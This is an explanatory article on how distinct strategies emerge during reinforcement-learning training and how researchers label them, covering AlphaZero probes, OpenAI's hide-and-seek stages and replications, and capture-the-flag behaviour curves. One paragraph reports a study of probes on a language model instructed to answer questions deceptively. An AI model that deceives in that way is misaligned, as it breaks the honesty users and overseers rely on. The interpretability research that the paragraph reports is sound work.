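# How distinct strategies appear during reinforcement-learning training, and what labelling them shows

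## Checkpoints, strategies and labels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in a given situation. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These usually start out random, so the agent plays almost randomly at first. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters, making actions that led to more reward more likely.

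The reward defines success but leaves open how to achieve it. An agent that began by moving at random may be building barricades millions of games later, and researchers want to know when that behaviour appeared and what came before it. Training overwrites the old parameters, so researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's network at particular points in training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for networks saved every 1,000 steps of a one-million-step run, about a thousand copies in all. A researcher can load any checkpoint, watch it play, give it chosen positions or examine its internal activity, and then attach a strategy label, which is a name or number for the strategy the checkpoint uses.

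Each training run has a seed, which sets its random starting point, and a strategy that appears with one seed may never appear with another. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) therefore plotted three separate runs of their hide-and-seek agents in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Three runs is a small sample, but a common one when each run takes a lot of compute.

### Self-play and tree search

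In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. This keeps the opponents at roughly the right strength, but it can also lead to forgetting, in which a new version loses the ability to beat an old one. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that successful systems generally train against a large and varied set of past versions as well as the latest. Murphy (2024) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained only against its current self can overfit, becoming good at beating one particular opponent.

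AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind trained on chess, shogi and Go, combines self-play with tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is the policy, a probability for every move, and v is an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search then runs many simulated continuations. At each position, it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability under p and that have led to positions with a high v. The final number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, from which the program picks its move. In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the search ran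 800 simulations before each self-play move.

Training feeds the result of the search back into the network. With z for the actual outcome of the game and θ for the parameters, the algorithm adjusts θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the estimate v towards the true result. The middle term pulls the raw policy p towards the moves the search weighted most heavily, and the last term keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

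Anyone labelling such an agent has to decide whether the label applies to the network alone or to the full program with search. The network alone might miss a threat that the full program finds by searching three moves ahead. McGrath and colleagues chose the network without search, to capture what they call the "intuitive" aspect of chess play. Their labels therefore describe the network's initial choice of move, which may differ from the move AlphaZero would play in a match.

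### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that an agent can learn something too hard to learn all at once. Leibo and colleagues coined the term autocurriculum for "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when adaptive units adapt to one another. An adaptive unit can be a learning agent, an evolving species or a whole society. A challenge is a change in how well one policy does compared with others.

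Their illustration begins with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. When a second player places white stones, each player's improvements become obstacles for the other, and this two-player game has occupied people for millennia.

The mechanism has three steps:

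1. One side improves. Player one shifts from strategy A to strategy B.
2. The other side's task changes. While player one used A, player two may have got the same result whatever it did, which left it nothing to learn from. Against B, its options lead to different results.
3. A new skill now pays. Player two's ordinary pursuit of reward leads it to the best reply to B, and once it has learned that reply, player one faces a changed task in turn.

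In hide-and-seek, a ramp becomes useful to the seekers once the hiders have learned to wall themselves in. Leibo and colleagues call it "exploration by exploitation" when an agent reaches new situations because its environment has changed, without deliberately experimenting.

If training works this way, it is reasonable to expect its history to fall into stages, each a response to the one before, but this is not guaranteed. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges recur and nothing accumulates. Even in Go and chess, where self-play seems to keep producing new ideas, strategies disappear. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, rediscovered several standard corner sequences from human Go and later dropped some of them for new variations. A researcher who finds a skill at one checkpoint therefore cannot assume that it is still present at the next.

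### Why the score does not name the strategy

The average reward at each checkpoint is not enough to identify the agents' strategies, because different behaviour can earn similar reward. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which three agents start at the centre of a plane and earn reward by climbing any of three equally distant hills. The researchers trained the group 50 times and picked out two runs with similar final reward. One agent behaved the same way in both runs and the other two behaved differently, but this difference did not affect the reward because every hill gave the same amount.

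Self-play makes reward curves even harder to interpret. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plays a copy of itself, taking each side equally often, averages zero reward at every checkpoint, however skilled it is. The curve can mislead even with two different teams. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they had discovered a new defence, probably because small teams often lacked the time to carry it out. Reward can also rise without a new strategy, when an agent executes an old one with fewer mistakes.

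Researchers can avoid the problem of the copy by measuring an agent's playing strength in matches against other players. Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's strength this way on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A rating still compresses all of an agent's play into one number, and one of two equally rated players may win by patient defence and the other by reckless attack. Sometimes players cannot be put in a single order of strength. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis that found rock-paper-scissors relations among versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen.

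### Stage names, rates and concept scores

Researchers have therefore added labels of their own, of three kinds that are easy to confuse.

A stage name covers a stretch of training, and each checkpoint in that stretch has only that name. Baker and colleagues divided their hide-and-seek runs into six stages. A rate measures how often or how much a behaviour occurs, and one checkpoint can have many rates. Silver and colleagues plotted the share of AlphaZero's self-play games that used each of twelve popular human openings, and Baker and colleagues followed tracking statistics such as the number of boxes locked in place. A concept score measures how accurately a researcher can read an idea, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity, and it doesn't require any particular behaviour. McGrath and colleagues computed concept scores for AlphaZero.

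The table follows an invented agent that guards a one-door house against an intruder, which is also learning. The researcher calls a checkpoint "door blocking" if the agent blocks the door in more than half of its games, and "chasing" otherwise. The concept is the intruder's distance from the door, and a score of 1 means the researcher can read that distance perfectly.

| Checkpoint | Stage name | Games in which the agent blocks the door | Concept score |
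|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million games | Chasing | 2% | 0.08 |
| 2 million games | Chasing | 11% | 0.57 |
| 3 million games | Chasing | 44% | 0.70 |
| 4 million games | Door blocking | 63% | 0.72 |
| 5 million games | Door blocking | 58% | 0.73 |

The stage names show one change in the agent, between three and four million games, but the rate of door blocking rose fastest a million games earlier, and the concept score made its largest jump before that. The onset of a behaviour or concept is the point at which it first passes a stated threshold, so it depends just as much on the threshold chosen. If the threshold for door blocking is lowered from 50% to 40%, the new stage begins at three million games, even though the agent is the same.

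Each column also leaves something out. The stage name at four million games doesn't show that the agent still leaves the door open in 37% of its games. The rate comes from self-play, so it depends on both players, and the later dip from 63% to 58% could mean that the agent has changed or that the intruder now prefers the window. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem in their concept scores by running every checkpoint on the same fixed collection of positions from human games. But an agent can have a high concept score and still never go near the door.

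### What a linear probe can and cannot show

The usual tool for computing a concept score is a linear probe. When a network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. In AlphaZero's case a layer produces 16,384 of them. A researcher takes many positions for which the value of the concept is known and fits a weighted sum that predicts this value from the activations z:

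g(z) = w · z + b

The weights w and the constant b belong to the probe. The network itself stays frozen; Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the name, stress that probes do not affect the training of the model. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes the sum into a probability. The researcher then tests the probe on positions left out of the fitting. For a concept c with a range of values, a common score is

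r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Repeating the procedure at every checkpoint produces a curve of the concept over training.

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to compute the concept from almost any input. Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes checking for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to be large for linear probes, but often not for more complex ones. Comparing the probe with one fitted to the raw input also matters, because a chess position already contains everything needed to work out whether a king is safe. The network's layers cannot add to that information, but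 they can rearrange it so that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw board and to random targets.

If a probe passes all these checks, the researcher knows that the concept can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses it to choose a move, because fitting w and b doesn't involve the network's moves. Belinkov describes experiments on language tasks in which a probe could read a property even though it was useless for the model's own task. McGrath and colleagues say that their probing measures correlation, not causation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

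To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts moves in a board game. Experimenters edited its activations until a probe's readout showed the board with one square changed. The predicted moves shifted to fit the rules on the changed board, which is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a different result for a network that solves Sudoku grids and mazes. Probes could decode many task variables from its activations, but deleting the directions the probes identified did little damage, in some cases no more than deleting random directions.

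Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on affect the output of a language model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of separate features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the size of the group. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On a held-out half of the data, the rates for the first two kinds of feature were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, so the ordering is better established than the size of the difference.

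A low probe score is also unreliable evidence that a concept is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models trained to count objects and found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. Probes could easily read the count from some final-layer activations that had no influence on the answer. A behavioural test checks a game-playing agent more directly, by placing it in a situation constructed so that it succeeds only if it acts on the concept. Both methods require someone to name the concept beforehand, so an idea that no researcher has thought of gets no score at any checkpoint.

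## Hide-and-seek agents and their six named stages

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the hide-and-seek experiment in 2019 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. Their agents played in a simulated physical world with movable objects, and six strategies appeared one after another over hundreds of millions of games. People named the strategies by watching recorded games, so the names could cover strategies nobody had thought of beforehand.

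### The game and the training

The arena holds one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of fixed walls. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab and drag a nearby box or ramp, and it can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in front of them and in their line of sight, which they receive as a list of positions and speeds, not as images.

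Each game, or episode, lasts 240 timesteps. For the first 40% of it, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody gets any reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. In the remaining 144 steps, each hider gets +1 at every step when the whole team is out of sight and −1 at every step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 steps and a seeker sees one of them for the other 44, each hider scores 100 − 44 = 56 and each seeker scores −56. Agents are also penalized for going too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching a box, moving a ramp or locking anything, so if they do these things regularly, it is because doing so affects who sees whom.

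The agents trained by self-play, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that keeps each change to the policy small. Each agent acted on its own observations and memory. A second network, used only during training, estimated future reward and could see the entire arena, including objects hidden from the agent. Both teams shared the same policy parameters, so a single checkpoint contains the play of both, and a stage name refers to the latest change in one team's play.

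### What made each strategy pay

At first, the agents move almost at random. A seeker that heads towards a hider keeps it in view for longer and earns more reward, and a hider that moves away also earns more. Baker and colleagues call this stage running and chasing, and the agents don't need objects for it. As the seekers get better at chasing, running away becomes a poor way to stay hidden.

After about 25 million games, the hiders begin fort building. During the preparation period they push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a closed shelter. The seekers cannot undo the locks, so a shelter finished in time can protect the hiders for the rest of the game. Building one also takes teamwork, because the whole team loses its reward if even one hider is visible. Baker and colleagues saw hiders divide the labour, each bringing its own box to the building site.

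About 75 million games after the hiders first shelter behind locked boxes, the seekers learn ramp use, in which they drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and drop inside.

The hiders respond with ramp defence only about 10 million games later. During preparation, they move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter. The delay may be short because the hiders could already drag and lock other objects and only had to do the same with ramps, but Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

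Agents can still climb a ramp that has been locked in place. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learn to bring a box to the locked ramp, walk up it and step onto the box. They then grab the box and push themselves forward. The simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it is off the ground, so the box slides with the seeker, who rides it to the shelter and looks or drops inside. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.

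In the last stage, surf defence, the hiders lock every box in the arena before the seekers can move, including boxes they don't need for the shelter, so the seekers have no box to ride.

These six stages closely follow the pattern of an autocurriculum. Using ramps helps only against forts, defending ramps helps only against ramp use, and surfing helps only once the simpler route over the wall is closed. The stages are very unevenly spaced, with the first four beginning within about 110 million games and the fifth about 270 million games later. Someone who stopped training at 200 million games, well after the last visible change, would have seen four stages and could reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning new strategies.

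Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence, the fourth stage, to be the last, and they were surprised when two more strategies appeared. OpenAI wrote in its post about the work that some of the strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported". Baker and colleagues later called the game's space of strategies "inherently bounded" and thought it unlikely to go beyond the six. That is a reasonable guess for a small arena with two kinds of movable object, but their earlier guess was too low.

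### Two counts for the same stage

The first three intervals add up to 25 + 75 + 10 = 110 million games before ramp defence. Baker and colleagues also report, more exactly, that their default network, with 1.6 million parameters, took 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training to reach this stage. At 240 timesteps a game, that is about 31.7 billion timesteps.

The round numbers come from the paper's description of when each strategy appeared during training, and the exact one comes from its discussion of how much computing the agents needed. Baker and colleagues do not explain the gap of 22 million games. The first figure may mark the earliest clear cases of ramp locking and the second the point at which the hiders did it consistently, or the figures may come from runs with different seeds. Either way, the order of the stages is the same, and the onset of ramp defence is uncertain by at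 least a fifth.

At the same speed of about 3.9 million games an hour, the 380 million games before box surfing appeared would have taken roughly four days on OpenAI's computers. A group with a tenth of the hardware would have needed over a month to see it.

### Tracking the stages with statistics

To follow the stages without watching every game, Baker and colleagues recorded the furthest that any box and any ramp moved, and how many of each were locked. They measured these over the full game and over the preparation period alone. They plotted the average of three runs along with the individual runs, then marked the six stages on the plots.

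| Stage | Team that changed | Approximate onset, in games | Statistic to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | None specific to objects |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million | Boxes moved and locked in preparation |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | Ramp movement over the full game |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | Ramps moved and locked in preparation |
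| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | Box movement over the full game |
| Surf defence | Hiders | After box surfing | Boxes locked in preparation |

The clearest case is fort building, when the hiders start to move and lock boxes far more during preparation. Measuring preparation separately also shows which team moved an object. Seekers cannot move in that period, so a hider must have dragged any ramp that travels across the arena. After preparation, either team could have moved it.

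The statistics support the stage names, but no one could have derived the names from them alone. A rise in the number of boxes locked during preparation is a sign of fort building at 25 million games and of surf defence several hundred million games later. Hiders building a fort lock the boxes that form their shelter, while hiders defending against surfing also lock boxes that they leave in the open, and the count does not show where the boxes are. Greater box movement late in training could also have many causes, and someone had to watch the games to see that a seeker was riding on top of a box.

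The researchers first named the behaviours they saw and then measured them through training, which let them add two stages they had not planned for. This approach also left the boundaries between stages to their judgement. They published no rule for assigning a checkpoint to a stage, such as "at least one ramp locked in half of all games", so another researcher with the same checkpoints might place the boundaries elsewhere. A later study clustered these checkpoints without using the names, which provides a partial check on the names. The curves also can't establish how sudden a change was, because their steepness at its onset depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

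### Conditions that changed which stages appeared

Batch size, the amount of play the learning algorithm processed at once, had a large effect on whether the agents reached ramp defence, the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues measured it in chunks of ten consecutive timesteps. With batches of 32,000 chunks or more, the agents reached ramp defence after broadly similar numbers of games, and larger batches mostly shortened the wall-clock time. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000 chunks, they did not reach it "in the allotted number of episodes", according to OpenAI's post. They might have reached it with more training, as the long wait before box surfing suggests, or they might have been stuck. One possible reason for getting stuck is that useful encounters with a ramp are rare early on, so a small batch contains too few for the algorithm to distinguish their effect from chance.

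In the standard game, the team sizes, number of boxes and wall layout change from one game to the next. When Baker and colleagues reduced this randomisation, fewer of the six stages appeared. In some cases the hiders used a simpler strategy, running away while holding a box between themselves and the seekers as a movable shield. None of the six names describes this form of tool use. A researcher who looked only for the six stages in such a run would have found no fort building and might have missed that the hiders were using boxes.

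Some smaller design choices also had large effects. The agents needed far more games when the researchers changed the minimum number of long boxes, which are convenient for building walls, or gave each agent its own lock instead of a team lock. In another test, the network that estimated future reward received only what the agent could observe. The sequence then stopped at ramp use, and the hiders did not learn the fourth strategy, although the rules of the game still allowed it.

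The full sequence also appeared when each agent had its own parameters, although training took more games. Baker and colleagues tried versions of the game with extra objects and objectives, and agents learned to use tools in those too. This game and this kind of training can therefore produce the six stages under fairly wide conditions, but that does not show that every hide-and-seek agent must go through them.

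### Where reward and movement disagreed with the names

The difference between a stage's name and the results of play is clearest in the final stage, surf defence. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. With nine boxes in the arena and 96 steps of preparation, a lone hider would have about ten steps for each box, including the time to reach it. The name accurately describes what the hiders learned to attempt, but a reader would probably take it to mean that they started winning more often. It doesn't indicate how often they completed the defence, or that their success depended on team size.

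Finer labels could have recorded this. One might report the share of games in which the hiders locked every box, separately for teams of one, two and three. Baker and colleagues plotted the average number of boxes locked, which mixes those cases. An average of five might mean that every team locks five boxes, or that large teams lock nearly all and small teams very few.

Baker and colleagues point out that Elo ratings cannot separate a new strategy from better execution of an old one. They also criticise their own movement statistics for recording distance without direction. Dragging a ramp five metres towards a shelter to attack it counts the same as dragging it five metres away to defend the shelter.

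Another part of the study shows that movement alone is weak evidence of purpose. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with no opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before, a method called count-based exploration. In one version, only the positions of the boxes counted, so the agents had a direct reason to push boxes to new places. They did so in what OpenAI describes as "a seemingly undirected fashion", and when the researchers counted more features, the agents interacted with objects in even less meaningful ways. A box that such an agent pushes around all game might travel as far as one that a hider uses for a fort, though the two agents look quite different to a person watching. This is a good reason to name strategies by eye and to be wary of tracking them afterwards with a single number.

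### Five tests outside the game

Since none of these measures was sufficient, Baker and colleagues built five new tasks to find out what the agents could do outside hide-and-seek. They used the same kinds of objects and the same actions. Three tasks concern memory and reasoning:

- In object counting, the agent stays in one place while six boxes slide to the left or right and disappear behind a wall. It then has to report how many went to each side.
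- In lock and return, the agent has to find a box in an arena with several rooms, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In sequential lock, there are four boxes in three rooms, and the agent has to lock them in a particular order that it cannot see. It must discover the order by trying, remember which boxes it has visited and use ramps to get from room to room.

The other two tasks involve handling objects. In construction from blueprint, the agent has to put a box on each of one to four marked sites. In shelter construction, it has to enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes.

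In object counting, the researchers probed the agent's memory state by training a small classifier on it and leaving the agent's network unchanged. In the other four tasks, they replaced the network's last layer with a new one and trained the entire network further. They wanted to see whether hide-and-seek had given it a head start over a randomly initialized network or one first trained by count-based exploration.

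The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the agents trained by count-based exploration and the agents that started from scratch at lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint. At object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents trained by count-based exploration. At shelter construction, they reached the same final reward as the agents that started from scratch, but took slightly longer.

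The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had the skill but could not use it in another setting after only a little extra training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in an entangled form. They think the successful transfers probably reused general features, such as ways of representing nearby objects, while building a shelter would have required reusing the skill itself. They did not examine the network's activations to check this. The name "fort building" describes what the agents did in the game where they learned it and does not imply a general ability to enclose things with boxes.

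Baker and colleagues then repeated the tests with policies from each of the six stages, so the stage names can be compared directly with measurements made outside the game. They found three patterns.

Performance on "lock and return" and "sequential lock", the two tasks that involve navigating and remembering places, improved as training went on. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' memory was getting better. No stage is named after memory, and a person watching the games would have had trouble seeing it improve, but better memory would plausibly help with almost every strategy. For instance, a hider that is going to lock all the boxes has to keep track of those it has already locked.

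Performance on the two construction tasks had no relation to the stage a policy came from. A policy from the surf-defence stage was not a reliably better starting point for building than one from much earlier, even though every stage after the first involves moving or locking objects. This counts against reading the stage names as steps in a growing skill with objects.

Performance on object counting changed during part of training but did not stay at its new level, so a researcher who tested only the final agents would have missed the change. The experiment does not show why it was temporary. Keeping count of hidden objects may have helped with one strategy and mattered less after the opponents changed, or the information may have remained in the network in a form that the small classifier could no longer read.

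Four of the five tests measure how quickly a network learns something new rather than what it can already do. The final layer is also replaced before testing, which removes some of what the agent had learned about choosing actions. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a skill is missing. The improvement in memory is easier to interpret, because a network is unlikely to get a growing head start on two navigation tasks without having learned something useful for them.

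### Later versions of the experiment

Other groups have since rerun the game, usually to test faster training methods. Their results show how reliable the sequence of stages and the episode counts are.

The closest replication is in *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. With the same arena, network and PPO settings as the original, its agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster in wall-clock time. The fastest version also needed fewer timesteps of play than OpenAI had reported, which Mei and colleagues attribute partly to training on fresher data. The number of games before a stage therefore depends on the training system too, so the figures of 25 and 100 million are best read as measurements of one setup.

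Mei and colleagues list four stages, which they call running and chasing, box lock, ramp use and ramp lock, and present them as the original study's findings. They used ramp lock as the endpoint for their comparisons, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the two later stages. They also tried an arena twice the size and measured progress there by counting the ramps locked during preparation. With the same computing resources, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp lock. The count is a sensible way to time the fourth stage, but it stops rising once the hiders lock both ramps in every game, and it would not show seekers learning to surf.

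Baker and colleagues introduced a smaller version of the game for quick tests. It has a single room in one corner of the arena, which hiders can make into a fort by blocking the doorway with a box. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used this version with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. In ordinary self-play, agents normally start every game from a fresh random layout. Chen and colleagues instead started most games from situations the agents had met before, favouring those where the agents' estimates of the outcome were changing quickly or disagreed with each other. Their agents went through all four stages up to ramp defence with half as many samples as ordinary self-play.

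The starting situations the method chose help explain why some stages take so long. While the hiders were learning to build forts, the method mostly started them inside the room, where they could quickly block the door. While the seekers were learning to use the ramp, it started them close to the walls. If agents learn a strategy sooner when they start close to a situation where it works, then part of the delay before each stage in the original experiment was probably the time agents took to reach such a situation by chance.

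Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022), in *AutoDIME*, put more weight on this element of chance. Kanitscheider also co-wrote the original study. They enlarged the one-room arena from six metres to nine, which makes a lucky discovery less likely, and doubled the game length to 160 timesteps. Two hiders played against two seekers. A second learning program, the teacher, chose where the boxes and the ramp started, and the researchers compared several ways of rewarding the teacher against random placement. They used at least eight seeds for each method, compared with three in the original study.

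| How the starting positions were chosen | Runs that reached ramp use | Runs that reached ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher rewarded when a copy of the agent chose differently | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher rewarded when two estimates of future reward differed | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher rewarded when the estimate of future reward was wrong | 100% | 100% |

With random placement, every run reached the first two stages quickly, but only a quarter reached ramp defence. Each row covers about eight runs, so one run changes a percentage by around 12 points. The difference between 25% and 36% therefore means little, but the difference between 25% and 100% is much harder to put down to luck. The stages that appeared in all three original runs were not inevitable even in a closely related game, and a study with three seeds could easily have missed how often the sequence stops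 early.

Kanitscheider and Edwards found that reward rose and fell too much to identify a stage. Hider reward falls as the seekers learn to chase, rises with the first barricades, falls with ramp use and rises again with ramp defence. They instead identified ramp use by ramp movement over the full game, and ramp defence by ramp movement during preparation. Averaging these statistics over all their seeds mixed runs that had reached a stage with runs that had not. A half-height curve in such a plot can mean that a few runs use the ramp a great deal and the rest hardly touch it.

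Ramp defence also takes a different form in the one-room arena. The hiders there drag the ramp into the room with them and block the doors, whereas those in the full game lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Both actions count as ramp defence because both keep the ramp from the seekers. But a researcher who counted locked ramps would miss the one-room version, and someone who knew only the name would not know which action to expect.

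"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also reports an anecdotal observation that the agents' estimate of future reward shifted quickly in most situations when a new skill appeared. Their choice of action, however, often changed substantially only at a few decisive moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp. If this is right, a stage that looks like a complete change of strategy may come from different choices at a few points in the game, while the rest of the policy stays much the same.

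*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the MirroS lab, describes the most recent version of the game, which replaces the learning process entirely. One hider plays against one seeker, each controlled by a pretrained model with broad knowledge from text and images on the web. The hider arranges the scene, then the seeker takes over. Both see the arena as generated first-person video and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and adds lessons to a written playbook, which it consults in the next round.

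The hiders had built a shelter with movable panels by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and the seekers had climbed a wall with a ramp by the tenth (at most 50). The report compares these counts with 25 million and 100 million games in the original experiment, but cautions that the comparison doesn't directly measure learning efficiency. The 2019 agents started with random parameters and had to discover that a box can block a view, while the pretrained agents already knew what ramps and walls are for and had to work out how to use them in this arena. Their training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which has been public for years.

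The comparison also uses two different definitions of when a behaviour starts. Baker and colleagues described behaviour that had become part of a policy playing millions of games. *AgentGarten* reports the round by which a behaviour had occurred in one recorded run, but not how often it occurred afterwards. Its last listed milestone is ramp use. In one game it describes, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short of the wall, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

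## Behaviour rates in capture the flag and simulated football

Naming each stretch of training after a single strategy, as in hide-and-seek, works well when each new strategy counters the previous one. But in a team game, players do several things in the same match, and a behaviour can become rare and later common again. Two DeepMind studies, one of capture the flag and one of simulated football, tracked many behaviours at once and plotted how often each occurred during training.

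### Capture the flag and its population of agents

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999. The journal *Science* published a version of the paper in 2019. Two teams of two players each have a flag in their base. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag and carrying it back to their own flag, which must be in place at the time. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from game to game, and each agent sees only the pixels on its own screen.

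Thirty agents learned at the same time, each with its own network. For every game, the training system picked one agent and then three others of similar strength. Each agent played about 450,000 games, or a little over four years of continuous play.

Agents learned nothing when their only reward was for the result of a game, because it came too rarely, once every five minutes. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The size of the reward for each event, its weight, started at random and changed during training. The system occasionally compared two agents, and if one looked too weak against the other, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward weights. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The rewards could therefore shift towards whatever helped agents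 win.

Because of this copying, a curve over the 450,000 games shows the behaviour of a family of related networks. A behaviour can become rarer because agents unlearned it, or because the descendants of an agent that rarely showed it took over the population.

### How each curve was made

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted curves for knowledge, reward weights and behaviour over the same 450,000 games and divided that period into three stages. Each kind of curve comes from a different procedure.

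For the knowledge curve, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. They trained a linear probe for each feature on the agent's internal state in 4.5 million game situations. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%. The curve shows a scaled average of the scores for all 200 features.

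Jaderberg and colleagues separately report the order in which the agents acquired knowledge, which this average does not show. Information about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation came later.

The researchers also looked for single neurons whose activity alone was enough to answer a question about the game. A neuron qualified if comparing its activity with one cut-off gave the right answer on more than 97% of the steps in 100 games. One such neuron was active only when the teammate held the flag. That information was already spread across the network after 45,000 games, but no single neuron carried it until around 200,000. Estimates of when this knowledge appeared therefore differ by about 155,000 games depending on the test used.

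Jaderberg and colleagues could read the reward weights directly from the training system, without a probe. They plotted the relative size of three of the 13. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for when opponents captured the flag both doubled.

The behaviour curves took the most work:

1. The researchers recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed. Two copies of the agent played against two copies of Bot 3, a scripted player of medium skill that does not learn.
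2. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate.
3. A neural network compressed the 30 × 56 = 1,680 facts in each clip to 128 numbers.
4. A clustering program sorted 400,000 clips into 32 groups with similar numbers.
5. The researchers interpreted the groups, giving them names such as "home base defence", and counted how often each occurred at different points in training.

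Each clip belongs to exactly one group, so the 32 rates add up to 100% and one can rise only if another falls. A five-minute game contains 150 clips per player, so a behaviour with a rate of 2% takes up six seconds of the game.

Bot 3 never changes, so any change in these rates must come from the agents, whereas in self-play it could also come from their opponents changing. But the trained agents won almost all their games against Bot 3, so these games may show few of the tactics that agents need against strong opponents.

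### A defence that faded and returned

The published figure shows three of the 32 behaviours. Opponent base camping, in which an agent waits in the other team's base for the flag to reappear, became common early. Teammate following became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Home-base defence became more common again towards the end.

A list of stages called camping, following and defending would misrepresent these curves, because agents had already defended before the last of these stages and did not keep following their teammates after learning to do so. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, kept building forts once they had learned how.

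Defining an onset doesn't solve the problem, because the usual definition records only the first time a behaviour passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence passes a 5% threshold at 50,000 games, falls to 2%, and passes 5% again at 350,000. The onset would be at 50,000 games, and the later return would go unrecorded. A researcher who saved only an early and a late checkpoint would find defence in both and might conclude that nothing had changed in between. If the researcher had saved only a middle and a late checkpoint, defence would look new in the late one.

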